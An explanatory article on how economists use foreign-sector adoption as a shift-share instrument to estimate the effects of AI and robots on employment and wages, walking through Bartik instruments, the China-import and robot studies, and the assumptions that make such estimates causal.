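# Foreign sector adoption as an instrument for the effects of AI on workers

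## Why comparing AI users with non-users does not show what AI does to workers

When a firm or an industry starts to use artificial intelligence (AI), its employment, its wages and the tasks of its workers often change too. Labour economists want to know how much of that change AI caused, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, often for reasons that also affect how many people they employ. Foreign sector adoption is one of the tools economists use to deal with this problem. They predict how much of a technology an American region uses from how much the same industries use in Europe, then check whether regions with higher predictions gained or lost jobs. The method became well known through work on industrial robots. Some economists now apply it to AI, both for American regions and for European firms, whose AI use they predict from that of American industries.

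### Firms that adopt AI were different beforehand

A growing firm may win new customers, hire people to serve them and buy AI subscriptions for the larger staff, all in the same year. Its headcount and AI spending would rise together even if AI had no effect on how many people it needed. Economists call this problem endogenous adoption, where adoption means actual use of the technology by a worker, a firm or an industry. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found many growing firms like this in the records of Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments. Among 21,559 American firms, the median firm that went on to adopt AI had increased its headcount by 6.0 percent in the year before, compared with 1.6 percent for the median firm that never adopted.

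Suppose that AI lowered adopters' headcount by 2 percent (an invented number) over the following year, and that both groups would otherwise have kept growing as before. Adopters would grow by 4.0 percent and non-adopters by 1.6 percent, so a simple comparison would suggest that AI raised employment growth by 2.4 percentage points when it had actually lowered it.

The bias can also run the other way, making AI look worse for jobs than it is. Suppose a firm with falling orders stops replacing people who leave and buys a chatbot to cover part of their work cheaply. Headcount falls after the AI arrives, but much of the fall would have happened anyway. It is hard to say how common such firms are. Companies do link job cuts to AI. Ellison (2026), citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports 87,714 AI-attributed cuts through May 2026, or 22 percent of the year's layoffs. Big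 Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40 percent of its staff. But the reasons companies give don't show how many of these jobs would have been cut anyway.

*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) lists labour shortages and wage growth among the forces that can drive AI investment. A firm that cannot fill its vacancies may adopt AI instead, in which case its headcount stalled and its wages rose before it adopted AI.

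To make the groups more alike, Kharazian and colleagues excluded firms that never adopted AI and compared each adopter with firms that had not adopted yet but would eventually spend a similar amount on AI. The third of adopters that spent most per employee had 10.2 percent more staff than the comparison firms over the two years after adoption, while lighter spenders showed no significant change. This comparison is better, but it still does not isolate the effect of AI. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months they checked, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from that of the later adopters. A firm may also start spending on AI in the same month it decides to expand.

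Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found the opposite in Denmark. By late 2025, employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 had fallen about 11 percent below the level projected from each firm's 2021 and 2022 employment, relative to comparable non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Firm size does not easily explain the contrast with the American result, since Ramp's heavy spenders averaged only about 27 employees. RF Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to administrative records through December 2024, found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or for firms that adopted them.

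Firms' choices could account for a good part of the spread in these studies' results, but not necessarily all of it, because the studies also differ in country, period and definition of adoption. Bonin and colleagues say they do not claim a causal effect, because one overarching strategy probably determines both a firm's use of AI and its employment. Their correction for past trends cannot solve this problem, since a decision made in 2023 to automate more and hire less would not show up in the firm's figures for 2021 and 2022.

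Non-users are also becoming scarce. In Denmark, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI, with more use at younger and more productive firms. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that firm size and digital infrastructure predict adoption among Danish firms. The remaining non-users are therefore increasingly unusual firms, which makes them a poor guide to how adopters would have fared without AI. Comparing whole industries doesn't help much either. In the slides for *Prompting Change* (2026), the three Danish central bank economists note that industries differ enormously in AI use and probably also in the other shocks they face at the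 same time.

### What an instrument does

Researchers could measure AI's effect better if something pushed some firms, but not others, towards AI for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects. Suppose a software vendor chose firms by lottery and gave the winners a large discount on AI. Half of the winners adopt it, compared with a fifth of the losers, and the winners' headcount then grows 0.6 percentage points more slowly. The discount therefore led 30 percent of the winners to adopt AI. If it affected headcount only through adoption, those firms account for the whole gap, so adopting AI lowered their growth by an average of 0.6 / 0.30 = 2 percentage points.

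The lottery in this example is an instrument: a variable that moves adoption but affects the outcome only through adoption. With z for the instrument, x for adoption and y for the change in employment, the set-up is a pair of equations:

x = a + πz + u

y = c + βx + ε

Economists want to estimate the effect β. Everything else that affects employment is in ε, including the growing firm's new customers and the shrinking firm's lost orders. An ordinary least squares (OLS) regression of y on x gives β plus a bias equal to the covariance of x and ε divided by the variance of x. The bias is positive if firms with good prospects buy more AI and negative if firms in trouble buy more.

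The equation for x is the first stage, the measured relation between the instrument and actual adoption. Substituting it into the equation for y shows that y changes by βπ for each unit of z. A regression of the outcome directly on the instrument, which economists call the reduced form, estimates that product. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives β, as the division by 0.30 did above. Two-stage least squares (2SLS) gives the same result and also allows for control variables and several instruments at once. It first predicts x from z, then regresses y on the predicted x, which contains only the variation in adoption that came from the instrument.

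The estimate depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through adoption. Researchers can check the first stage by running the regression, but they can't check the exclusion restriction this way because ε is unobserved. Suppose the lottery winners spent some of the saved money on extra staff, which added 0.3 points to their growth. The reduced form would shrink from −0.6 to −0.3 and the estimated effect from −2 to −1, because dividing by the first stage of 0.30 more than triples any such bias.

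### Shares at home, shifts from elsewhere

Economists can rarely assign a technology at random across a whole economy, so they look for something similar in ordinary data. Many also study places instead of firms, because a firm that expands with a new technology may take customers and staff from its neighbours, and a wider area includes them all. The usual American unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labour market. Tolbert and Sizer built these zones from 1990 census data on commuting. Many studies use the 722 zones that cover the mainland United States.

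The standard way to predict what hits a place is a shift-share measure, a sum over industries:

exposure of place r = Σⱼ (shareᵣⱼ × shiftⱼ)

The share is industry j's fraction of a place's employment, usually fixed at an earlier date. The shift is the change in that industry as a whole, such as robots added per thousand workers. If car-making adds 10 robots per thousand workers, a place with a fifth of its workers in car plants gets an exposure of 0.20 × 10 = 2 from that industry, and a place with a fiftieth of its workers there gets 0.2. Exposure in this sense is predicted from the place's mix of industries, without counting the robots there.

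Bartik (1991), in *Who Benefits from State and Local Economic Development Policies?*, used a measure of this kind as an instrument to estimate how local job growth affects local people. A city can gain jobs because employers want more workers or because more people want to live there, and the two push wages in opposite directions. OLS combines the two effects, and Bartik expected it to understate the effect of employers' demand on wages and unemployment. The instrument was each city's predicted job growth, calculated by applying each industry's national growth rate to the city's mix of industries. Bartik argued that national demand for a city's exports is unlikely to be correlated with local amenities or zoning rules.

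In Bartik's 1991 book, the "shift" is the part of growth that comes from local industries growing faster or slower than the same industries nationally, which the instrument leaves out. Today the word means the industry-wide change that goes into the instrument. The idea was not entirely new in 1991. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, trace the decomposition to Perloff in 1957 and an early use as an instrument to Freeman in 1980, and they credit Blanchard and Katz with making Bartik's version popular in 1992.

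Bartik's shifts were national, which causes trouble when the national change is itself partly a response to what American workers and firms are doing. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, dealt with this by taking the shifts from abroad. They studied imports from China, which rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. They gave each commuting zone a slice of the national rise in imports, industry by industry, according to its share of national employment in the industry, and divided by the zone's total employment. Rearranged, this is a shift-share measure:

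exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ)

Here Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ is the share of zone i's workers in industry j, and ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ is the rise in Chinese imports per American worker in that industry.

American imports of Chinese furniture, for example, may rise because Americans want more furniture. Imports and American furniture jobs then go up together, and a plain regression understates the damage from Chinese competition. The growing firm posed the same problem. Autor and colleagues therefore built an instrument using the same formula but the Chinese imports of eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. They also used employment figures from ten years earlier, in case local employers had already reacted to the competition they saw coming. They argued that the common cause of rising Chinese imports in these countries and the United States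 was China's market reforms, rapid productivity growth and entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. A shift-share measure that uses shifts from other countries is a foreign-exposure instrument.

In Autor and colleagues' plots for 1990 to 2007, an extra $1,000 of predicted imports per worker went with about $820 of extra measured imports (a first stage of 0.82) and a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs (the reduced form). Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives −0.41 points for each $1,000 of actual imports. The preferred specification, which treats the 1990s and the 2000s as separate periods and adds more controls, gives −0.596, while OLS gives −0.171. Measurement error in local employment seems to explain about a quarter of the difference between these two estimates, and Autor and colleagues attribute the rest to the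 endogeneity of imports.

Even with foreign shifts, the instrument picks up demand along with China's supply if shoppers in Germany and the United States want more of the same goods at the same time. Autor and colleagues tested this by dropping suspect industries. Without steel, flat glass and cement, which housing booms in several rich countries may have lifted together, the estimate moved from −0.60 to −0.57. Without computers it moved to −0.68, which fits the idea that shared demand for electronics had been hiding some of the harm. They also checked earlier decades, when there should have been no effect. Zones that Chinese imports would hit later had no unusual decline in manufacturing jobs in the 1970s, and only a weak and insignificant one in the 1980s. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues were less reassured. For the industries that count most towards the estimate, they found that places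 with more of the industry were already on a different path from places with less of it, which might explain part of the large effects in the 2000s.

The trade economists also could not rule out that some technology common to all rich countries might have weakened their labour-intensive industries and so drawn in the Chinese goods. In work on robots and AI, economists want to measure the effects of just such a technology. The foreign-exposure instrument keeps its form, with robots or AI in the same industries abroad replacing Chinese imports, but the shock no longer has an outside source. German and Danish firms choose to adopt these machines just as American firms do, possibly for the same reasons. Did the design nonetheless isolate what robots did to American workers, and can it do the same for AI, which arrived in many countries at once and changes tasks in almost every industry?

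## How the instrument for robot adoption was built and what it found

Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack without an operator, and engineers can reprogram them for a different job. Looms and lifts are not industrial robots, because each does only one thing. American industry had 35 robots per 10,000 workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020, according to *Robots and Workers* by Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025). In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated how the rise up to 2007 affected employment and wages in the 722 commuting zones. They used a foreign-exposure instrument, as Autor and colleagues had done to study Chinese imports.

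Dutch data support the choice to study places instead of firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found that Dutch firms with robots employed about 4 percent more people than similar firms without them, while employment fell at firms whose competitors had adopted robots.

### How robots can lower or raise employment

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an industry must complete a fixed list of tasks for every unit it makes. Robots can do a share θ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Advances in robotics raise θ.

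When θ rises, robots take over work that people used to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Suppose 100 workers build 1,000 cars a year and robots then take over a tenth of the tasks. The plant needs only 90 workers to build the same number of cars, and it would have to sell about 1,110 cars a year to keep all 100.

The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Robots do their tasks more cheaply, so cars get cheaper, people buy more cars and more of other things, and firms need more workers for the tasks that robots can't do. The size of this effect depends on the cost saving. If robots do a tenth of the tasks for 30 percent less than workers, the total cost of the tasks falls by only 3 percent, which is unlikely to sell 11 percent more cars. The model also includes an income effect, in which households that earn more from capital choose to work a little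 less.

A robot therefore tends to reduce employment and wages if it is only slightly cheaper than a worker, but it can raise both if it is far cheaper. In the model, by contrast, investment that improves a machine at a task it already does displaces nobody, so it always raises employment and wages.

### The adjusted penetration of robots

Nobody can observe θ, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred its growth from robot counts. A simplified version, which leaves out buildings and other machinery, shows how. Let X be an industry's output, made by L workers who complete n tasks each and M robots that complete m tasks each. People do the share 1 − θ of the tasks and robots do the share θ, so

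nL = (1 − θ)X

mM = θX

Differentiating both equations and combining them gives

(n / m) × dθ / (1 − θ) = dM / L − (dX / X) × (M / L)

The left side is the displacement effect, scaled by how many tasks a worker completes compared with a robot. The right side, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the adjusted penetration of robots (APR), contains only measurable quantities. The term dM / L is the number of new robots per worker. The last term subtracts the robots the industry would have needed anyway to keep up with its growing output.

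If an industry with 1,000 workers and 10 robots adds 7 robots while its output grows by 20 percent, it would have needed 0.20 × 10 = 2 more robots with unchanged technology, so its adjusted penetration is 7 − 2 = 5 robots per thousand workers. The adjustment made little difference because most industries had few robots in 1993. The plain increase in robots per worker accounts for 96 percent of the variation in adjusted penetration across industries between 1993 and 2007. Electronics, which already had many robots, is the exception.

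For the instrument, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated APR for each industry j in five European countries and took the average:

APRⱼ = (1/5) Σₖ [ (M₂₀₀₇ − M₁₉₉₃) / L₁₉₉₀ − g × M₁₉₉₃ / L₁₉₉₀ ]

Inside the brackets, M is the number of robots in industry j in country k in the given year, L₁₉₉₀ is the industry's 1990 workforce there in thousands, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007.

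The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that surveys robot suppliers every year. Its figures cover about 90 percent of the world market and divide the economy into 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. The IFR could not assign about 30 percent of the robots to an industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo spread these across industries in the same proportions as the rest. The IFR does not break down the United States figures by industry before 2004, which is another reason, besides endogenous adoption, to use European figures for the 1990s.

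### Why these five countries, and why the workforce of 1970

Robot adoption can be endogenous, just as AI adoption can. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of carmakers that install robots because unions push up wages. A recession in Detroit could also change both the number of jobs there and what the car industry spends on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted a shift that reflects advances in what robots can do and excludes such American events.

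Acemoglu and Restrepo chose Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden because firms there had more robots than American firms in 1993 and added more afterwards. If an industry automates a task in these countries first and the same American industry follows, the cause is probably that robots have become able to do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo trace much of Europe's lead to ageing populations, which left employers short of middle-aged production workers. American industries did not cause that shortage, which supports treating European robot adoption as independent of conditions in American industries.

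The choice of countries was limited because the IFR has industry figures going back to the 1990s for only nine European countries. Norway and Britain were behind the United States in robot adoption, and Spain was ahead only in car-making. Germany was so far ahead of everyone else that Acemoglu and Restrepo thought its path would be less informative about American industries, so they left it out. Adding Germany to the remaining five, or averaging all nine countries, also gives negative and significant effects, so the result does not depend on this selection.

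Choosing countries that lead in robot adoption does not help with common shocks, which are events other than the technology that affect the same industry in several countries. For example, competition from Asia could push both French and American carmakers to automate.

Local workforces could also be a source of bias. Acemoglu and Restrepo took each industry's share of a zone's employment from the 1970 census, before robots had spread. By 1990 the first robots might already have changed who worked where. An industry that happened to have an unusually good or bad year in 1990 would also tend to drift back towards normal afterwards, and the regression could mistake that drift for an effect of robots. Shares from 1970 reflect long-standing specialisation, such as Detroit's in cars. Each zone's exposure is then

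exposureᵣ = Σⱼ (shareᵣⱼ,₁₉₇₀ × APRⱼ)

Suppose European industries added 10 robots per thousand workers in car-making, 2 in food and none in services. The table shows two invented zones.

| | Cars | Food | Services | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European robots added per thousand workers | 10 | 2 | 0 | |
| Zone A, share of workers | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 = 2.2 |
| Zone B, share of workers | 2% | 10% | 88% | 0.02 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.4 |

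The food industry adds the same 0.2 to both zones, so the difference of 1.8 comes from cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each unit of exposure lowers the employment rate by about 0.45 percentage points. The employment rate should therefore fall about 1.8 × 0.45 = 0.8 points further in zone A than in zone B, a loss of roughly 800 more jobs for every 100,000 people.

Among real zones, exposure in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, is about one robot per thousand workers higher than in Omaha, at the 25th. Exposure in Detroit is about nine robots per thousand workers higher than in West Palm Beach, which is near the bottom. Car-making accounts for much of this variation, as in the invented example.

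### What happened in the exposed zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo first ran the reduced form, regressing changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007 on exposure calculated from European robot adoption. They stopped in 2007 to exclude the Great Recession. They measured employment as the share of the population with a private-sector job, excluding the self-employed. The wage regressions follow 250 groups of workers in each zone, defined by age, sex, education and race. Otherwise, average wages might appear to rise simply because low-paid workers had lost their jobs.

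The table gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers in the exposure measure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Specification | Employment rate (points) | Hourly wages (percent, approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for broad region only | −0.45 (0.09) | −1.22 (0.16) |
| Adding demographics | −0.41 (0.08) | −1.02 (0.13) |
| Adding manufacturing shares | −0.43 (0.06) | −0.87 (0.13) |
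| Adding Chinese imports and routine jobs | −0.45 (0.06) | −0.88 (0.13) |
| The same, without the most exposed 1% of zones | −0.57 (0.14) | −0.78 (0.27) |
| The same, counting every zone equally | −0.52 (0.12) | −0.93 (0.21) |

Adding most of the controls hardly changes the employment estimate, which is some reassurance that exposure to robots is not picking up the effect of one of them. Chinese imports were the most obvious rival explanation, but they and robots mostly affected different industries. Across the 13 manufacturing industries, the correlation between European robot adoption and the rise in American imports from China is −0.39. The estimate does depend on a control for textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots and were losing jobs quickly because of trade and digital media. Without this control, the estimated loss of employment is about 30 percent smaller.

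Acemoglu and Restrepo also treated the 1990s and the 2000s as separate periods, so they could allow for a steady trend in each zone. With these trends included, the employment estimate was −0.51 (0.08). This test is demanding because it uses only differences between the two periods within each zone, such as the faster spread of robots in car plants after 2000.

The losses fell mostly on machinists, assemblers, welders and other people in routine manual work, as one would expect if robots were the cause. Employment fell by 0.57 points among men and 0.34 among women. About three-quarters of the people without work left the labour force instead of looking for another job. No occupation or education group clearly gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate. Employment and wages did not fall, and may have risen, in zones whose industries added more capital in general or more computers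 and software. This fits the model's distinction between automation and better tools.

Only 0.16 of the 0.45 points came from manufacturing. The rest came from businesses such as building firms, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. This part of the result may depend on the country. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that predicted robot exposure also reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but new jobs in services, especially services to local businesses, made up for the losses, so total employment did not fall.

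### Testing the two decades before the robots

To check whether exposed zones were already losing jobs, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at earlier decades, as Autor and colleagues had done. They regressed changes in employment and wages between 1970 and 1990 on exposure to the robots that arrived after 1993. The estimates were 0.006 points (0.070) for employment and 0.145 percent (0.243) for wages. Both are statistically indistinguishable from zero and precise enough to rule out earlier declines as large as the later ones.

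Those two estimates weight zones by population, and the pre-trend test is weaker when every zone counts equally. The estimate for employment before 1990 is then −0.22 (0.15). This is not significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.08, which nearly reaches the equally weighted estimate of −0.52 for 1990 to 2007. The pre-trend test alone therefore cannot rule out that employment in the smaller exposed zones was already falling, relative to other zones, at a similar pace.

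Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for each zone's own change in employment between 1970 and 1990, and the equal-weight estimate for the robot period stayed at −0.55. When they controlled for how fast each zone's industries had been shrinking nationally before 1990, the estimate was −0.40. Past decline therefore explains at most a modest part of the result. None of these checks can detect a shock that began after 1990 and hit the robot-using industries at the same time as the robots.

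### From exposure to the effect of an American robot

The reduced form estimates the effect of exposure to robots as measured by European robot counts. To estimate the effect of an American robot, Acemoglu and Restrepo needed the first stage, which relates European to American adoption. They calculated an American version of exposure from American robot counts and each zone's employment shares in 1990. Because the American industry figures begin in 2004, they scaled the growth from 2004 to 2007 to a 14-year equivalent.

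The same industries added the most robots per worker in Europe and America. Carmakers, plastics and chemicals firms, and makers of metal products added more than 7.5 per thousand workers, while textiles, furniture, paper and printing added few. Across zones, each additional robot per thousand workers in European exposure was associated with 1.15 more in American exposure. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, was about 34, above the minimum of 10 that economists often look for.

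Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives −0.448 / 1.15 = −0.39 points for employment and −0.884 / 1.15 = −0.77 percent for wages, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.15. Scaling three years of American data up to 14 seems to introduce little error. When Acemoglu and Restrepo instead filled the gap using the growth of all American robots between 1993 and 2004, they got −0.40 for employment.

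The 2017 working paper version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* used a different instrument, the 30th percentile of robot use among the nine European countries, because the American total had followed it closely. The reduced-form estimate for employment was −0.75, compared with −0.45 in the published version, because the earlier instrument measured robots on a smaller scale. One more American robot per thousand workers was estimated to lower employment by 0.37 percentage points and wages by 0.73 percent, almost the same as in the published version, because dividing by the first stage cancels the scale of the instrument.

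The choice of years makes more difference. The two-stage estimate for employment is −0.59 points for 2000 to 2007 and −0.25 for 1990 to 2014. Wages fell by about 1.1 to 1.2 percent in both periods. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in exposed zones kept falling after 2007 and that this brought some of the jobs back.

This first stage is limited because both sides are predicted from a zone's mix of industries. Nobody has robot counts by commuting zone for these years, so the regression cannot show that plants in Detroit bought robots at the rate their industry did nationally. Indirect evidence suggests that exposed zones did use more robots, since robot integrators, the companies that install and program them, are more common there.

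### From relative to aggregate effects

An effect of 0.39 points is large. One more robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, and 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per thousand people, so each robot reduces employment by about six jobs. But this is a relative effect, the difference between more and less exposed zones. The regression's constant absorbs any effect that robots have on all zones equally, along with all other national trends.

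In an example with two zones of equal size, zone A gets 2 robots per thousand workers and loses 1.2 points of employment as a result, while zone B gets none. The robots also make goods cheaper nationwide and earn money for their owners, who spend it in both zones, and this raises employment by 0.4 points in each. Employment therefore falls by 0.8 points in A and rises by 0.4 in B. The gap is 1.2 points, so a regression would estimate a loss of 0.6 points for each robot per thousand workers. But the average zone has 1 robot per thousand workers and has lost only 0.2 points.

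Acemoglu and Restrepo could not get the 0.4 from the regression, so they calculated it from a version of their model in which zones trade with one another. In the first of three steps, they took eight numbers from outside the regressions. These included a cost saving of 30 percent when a robot replaces a worker, output per robot equal to that of three people, and an estimate from trade research of how readily buyers switch between the same good from different zones.

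They then estimated how strongly the supply of robot services responds to price and how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, choosing the two values that make the model reproduce the local estimates of −0.39 and −0.77. Using this model, they calculated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent. This is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot instead of six.

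The model's two unknowns are set to match the two local estimates, so its fit to them is no evidence for it. Its other predictions are a better test. It implies that robot use should have risen by 136 percent, and the actual increase was 139 percent. It also attributes about two-thirds of the fall in labour demand in an exposed zone to local services, in line with the regressions. Acemoglu and Restrepo varied several of the outside numbers within what they considered a reasonable range, and the answer changed little.

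The assumed cost saving still does a lot of the work. In the simpler version of the model, without trade between zones, and leaving aside the small income effect, robots raise employment only if the saving exceeds

(1 − α + η) / (1 + η)

Here α is the weight of tasks in production, as opposed to other capital, and η measures how steeply the price of robot services rises as a zone uses more of them. With Acemoglu and Restrepo's values of 0.67 and 0.79, the threshold is a saving of about 63 percent, roughly twice what they assume. In this model, robots that cost about 30 percent less than a worker reduce employment, while robots that cost about a third as much as a worker would increase it.

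The 2017 working paper left even less to the data. Its formula for the aggregate effect on employment was

(1 + η) / (1 + ε) × (π − 1) × (1 / γ) × average exposure

where π is the cost saving as a fraction, ε measures how much wages must rise to draw in more workers, and γ is a worker's productivity compared with a robot's. A saving is always less than the whole cost, so π − 1 is always negative, and robots could only reduce total employment in that model, whatever the regressions found. Acemoglu and Restrepo then preferred an aggregate loss of 0.34 points and 0.5 percent of wages. Counting only the jobs lost in the industries that used most robots, they got 0.18 points and 0.25 percent. Between the two versions of the study, the relative effect on employment barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.39 points, while the preferred aggregate effect fell from 0.34 to 0.2, so most of that fall must come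 from changes in the model.

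## The assumptions that make a shift-share estimate causal

The estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.39 points is causal only if exposure to robots is unrelated to everything else that changed employment in the exposed zones. This is hard to judge because exposure combines local industry shares that are decades old with recent shifts that are the same for every zone. Econometricians have two arguments for why such a combination can be a valid instrument, one based on the shares and one on the shifts, and either is enough if it holds.

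### When the shares are as good as random

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues make the argument from shares. It has two premises:

1. For every industry in the measure, employment would have changed by the same amount in places with a lot of the industry and in places with little of it if the technology had never arrived.
2. The size of a place's share in these industries predicts how much of the technology it adopted.

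If both premises hold, each industry's share is a valid instrument by itself. Exposure is the sum of these shares weighted by the shifts, and a weighted sum of valid instruments is also valid, so the shifts can affect the instrument's strength but not its validity. The design is then a set of difference-in-differences comparisons, one per industry, between places where the industry's share is large and places where it is small.

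Premise 1 is easier to believe for some shares than for others. In 2009 David Card studied how easily immigrants and native workers can replace each other, using the share of residents from each of 38 countries in 124 American cities in 1980. A city's Mexican share in 1980 predicts where later Mexican migrants settled and perhaps not much else. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested the premise and found that Mexico accounts for half of Card's estimate for workers with a high-school education. A city's 1980 Mexican share does not predict the wage gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 or 1990, but it does in 2000, the year Card studied. The Philippine share, which matters most for college graduates, is correlated with the gap in all three years, so the premise is harder to believe for that share.

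Industry shares are harder to defend. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, call them "generic" because they predict how strongly almost any industry shock affects a place, and they name Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study as an example. That study and Autor and colleagues' study of Chinese imports use essentially the same instruments, past industry shares, for two different treatments. If a zone's share of furniture workers affects its employment through Chinese imports, then the share does not affect employment only through robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese imports, but that does not account for unmeasured shocks. Even if the government had assigned car plants to towns at random in 1970, the towns that got them would still have been exposed to every later shock to car-making.

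### How much each industry contributes

Let sᵣⱼ be the share of industry j in zone r, gⱼ the shift of that industry, and zᵣ = Σⱼ sᵣⱼgⱼ the zone's exposure. Let x̃ᵣ and ỹᵣ be the zone's adoption and its change in employment after taking out whatever the control variables explain. The two-stage estimate is

β̂ = Σᵣ zᵣỹᵣ / Σᵣ zᵣx̃ᵣ

Writing out zᵣ and adding up over zones before industries gives

β̂ = Σⱼ gⱼAⱼ / Σⱼ gⱼBⱼ, where Aⱼ = Σᵣ sᵣⱼỹᵣ and Bⱼ = Σᵣ sᵣⱼx̃ᵣ

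A researcher who used only industry j's share as the instrument would get the estimate β̂ⱼ = Aⱼ / Bⱼ. The full estimate is therefore a weighted sum of these one-industry estimates:

β̂ = Σⱼ ωⱼβ̂ⱼ, where ωⱼ = gⱼBⱼ / Σₖ gₖBₖ

The ωⱼ are the Rotemberg weights, which add up to one. An industry has a large weight if its shift is large and its share predicts adoption well. Under the argument from shares, the weights measure how sensitive the overall estimate is to a bad instrument. If an unrelated event biases the estimate for one industry by 0.2 points and that industry has a weight of 0.8, the overall estimate is off by 0.16 points.

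When a zone's shares add up to one, adding the same constant to every shift changes the weights but not β̂, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean from each shift.

### When the shifts are as good as random

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, start from the shifts instead. Their argument allows places with different industries to differ in any way at all, but it needs the following premises:

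1. The expected shift is the same for every industry, whatever the industry's size and whatever else was happening in the places that specialise in it.
2. There are many shifts, they are unrelated to one another, and no industry has a large share of average employment.
3. Places specialise enough for the shifts to make a difference to how much they adopt.

Suppose the government assigned subsidies to hundreds of industries by lottery. Regions with many skilled industries might be growing faster for other reasons, but those industries would be no more likely than others to draw a large subsidy, so a region's average subsidy would be unrelated to its other advantages. With only three industries, the largest subsidy could easily go to an industry whose regions were already doing well, and studying more regions would not fix this.

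Premise 1 can hold after controlling for known differences between industries. For example, if subsidies tend to be larger in skill-intensive industries, the researcher can control for each region's total share of employment in those industries.

The formal case comes from the same rearranged sum. Let sⱼ be the average share of industry j across zones, and let ȳⱼ and x̄ⱼ be the averages of ỹᵣ and x̃ᵣ across zones, with each zone counted according to its share of industry j. Then, counting zones equally,

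β̂ = Σⱼ sⱼgⱼȳⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼgⱼx̄ⱼ

If each zone's shares add up to one, the shift-share estimate equals the one from a two-stage regression across industries, with the shifts as the instrument and the average shares as the weights.

The two invented zones from the previous section show that the regional and industry estimates agree. Zone A has 20 percent of its workers in cars, 10 percent in food and 70 percent in services. Zone B has 2, 10 and 88 percent. Exposure is 2.2 in A and 0.4 in B, and employment falls 0.8 points further in A. If adoption equals exposure, the regional estimate is −0.8 / 1.8 = −0.44. The table gives the industry version, with outcomes and adoption measured as deviations from the mean of the two zones.

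| | Cars | Food | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share (sⱼ) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Shift (gⱼ) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average change in employment (ȳⱼ) | −0.33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average adoption (x̄ⱼ) | 0.74 | 0 | −0.10 |

The employment figure for cars is (0.20 × −0.4 + 0.02 × 0.4) / 0.22 = −0.33, close to zone A's −0.4 because most car workers are there. Food contributes nothing because its share is the same in both zones, and services contribute nothing because their shift is zero. The industry estimate is therefore (0.11 × 10 × −0.33) / (0.11 × 10 × 0.74) = −0.36 / 0.81 = −0.44, as before.

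This result means that if a regression on 722 commuting zones relies on the shifts for its causal argument, it has as many comparisons as there are industries. The zones only convert industry shocks into local ones. Borusyak and colleagues therefore advise against the shift argument when a researcher would not trust the shifts as an instrument in a regression across industries.

### The effective number of shifts

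A plain count of industries exaggerates how much evidence there is if a few of them employ most people. Borusyak and colleagues use the effective number of shifts:

effective number = 1 / Σⱼ sⱼ²

With J industries of equal size, the effective number of industries is J. In the example, which has three industries, it is 1 / (0.11² + 0.10² + 0.79²) = 1 / 0.646, or about 1.5. Leaving out services and rescaling the other two shares to sum to one gives 2.0.

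The same thing happens in Autor and colleagues' study of Chinese import competition, which covered 397 manufacturing industries in two periods. Services made up over 70 percent of average employment shares and had a shift of zero. The effective number of shifts is 3.5 with services and 191.6 without them. With services included, the regression mostly compares factory towns with other places, and factory towns were losing jobs for many reasons besides Chinese imports.

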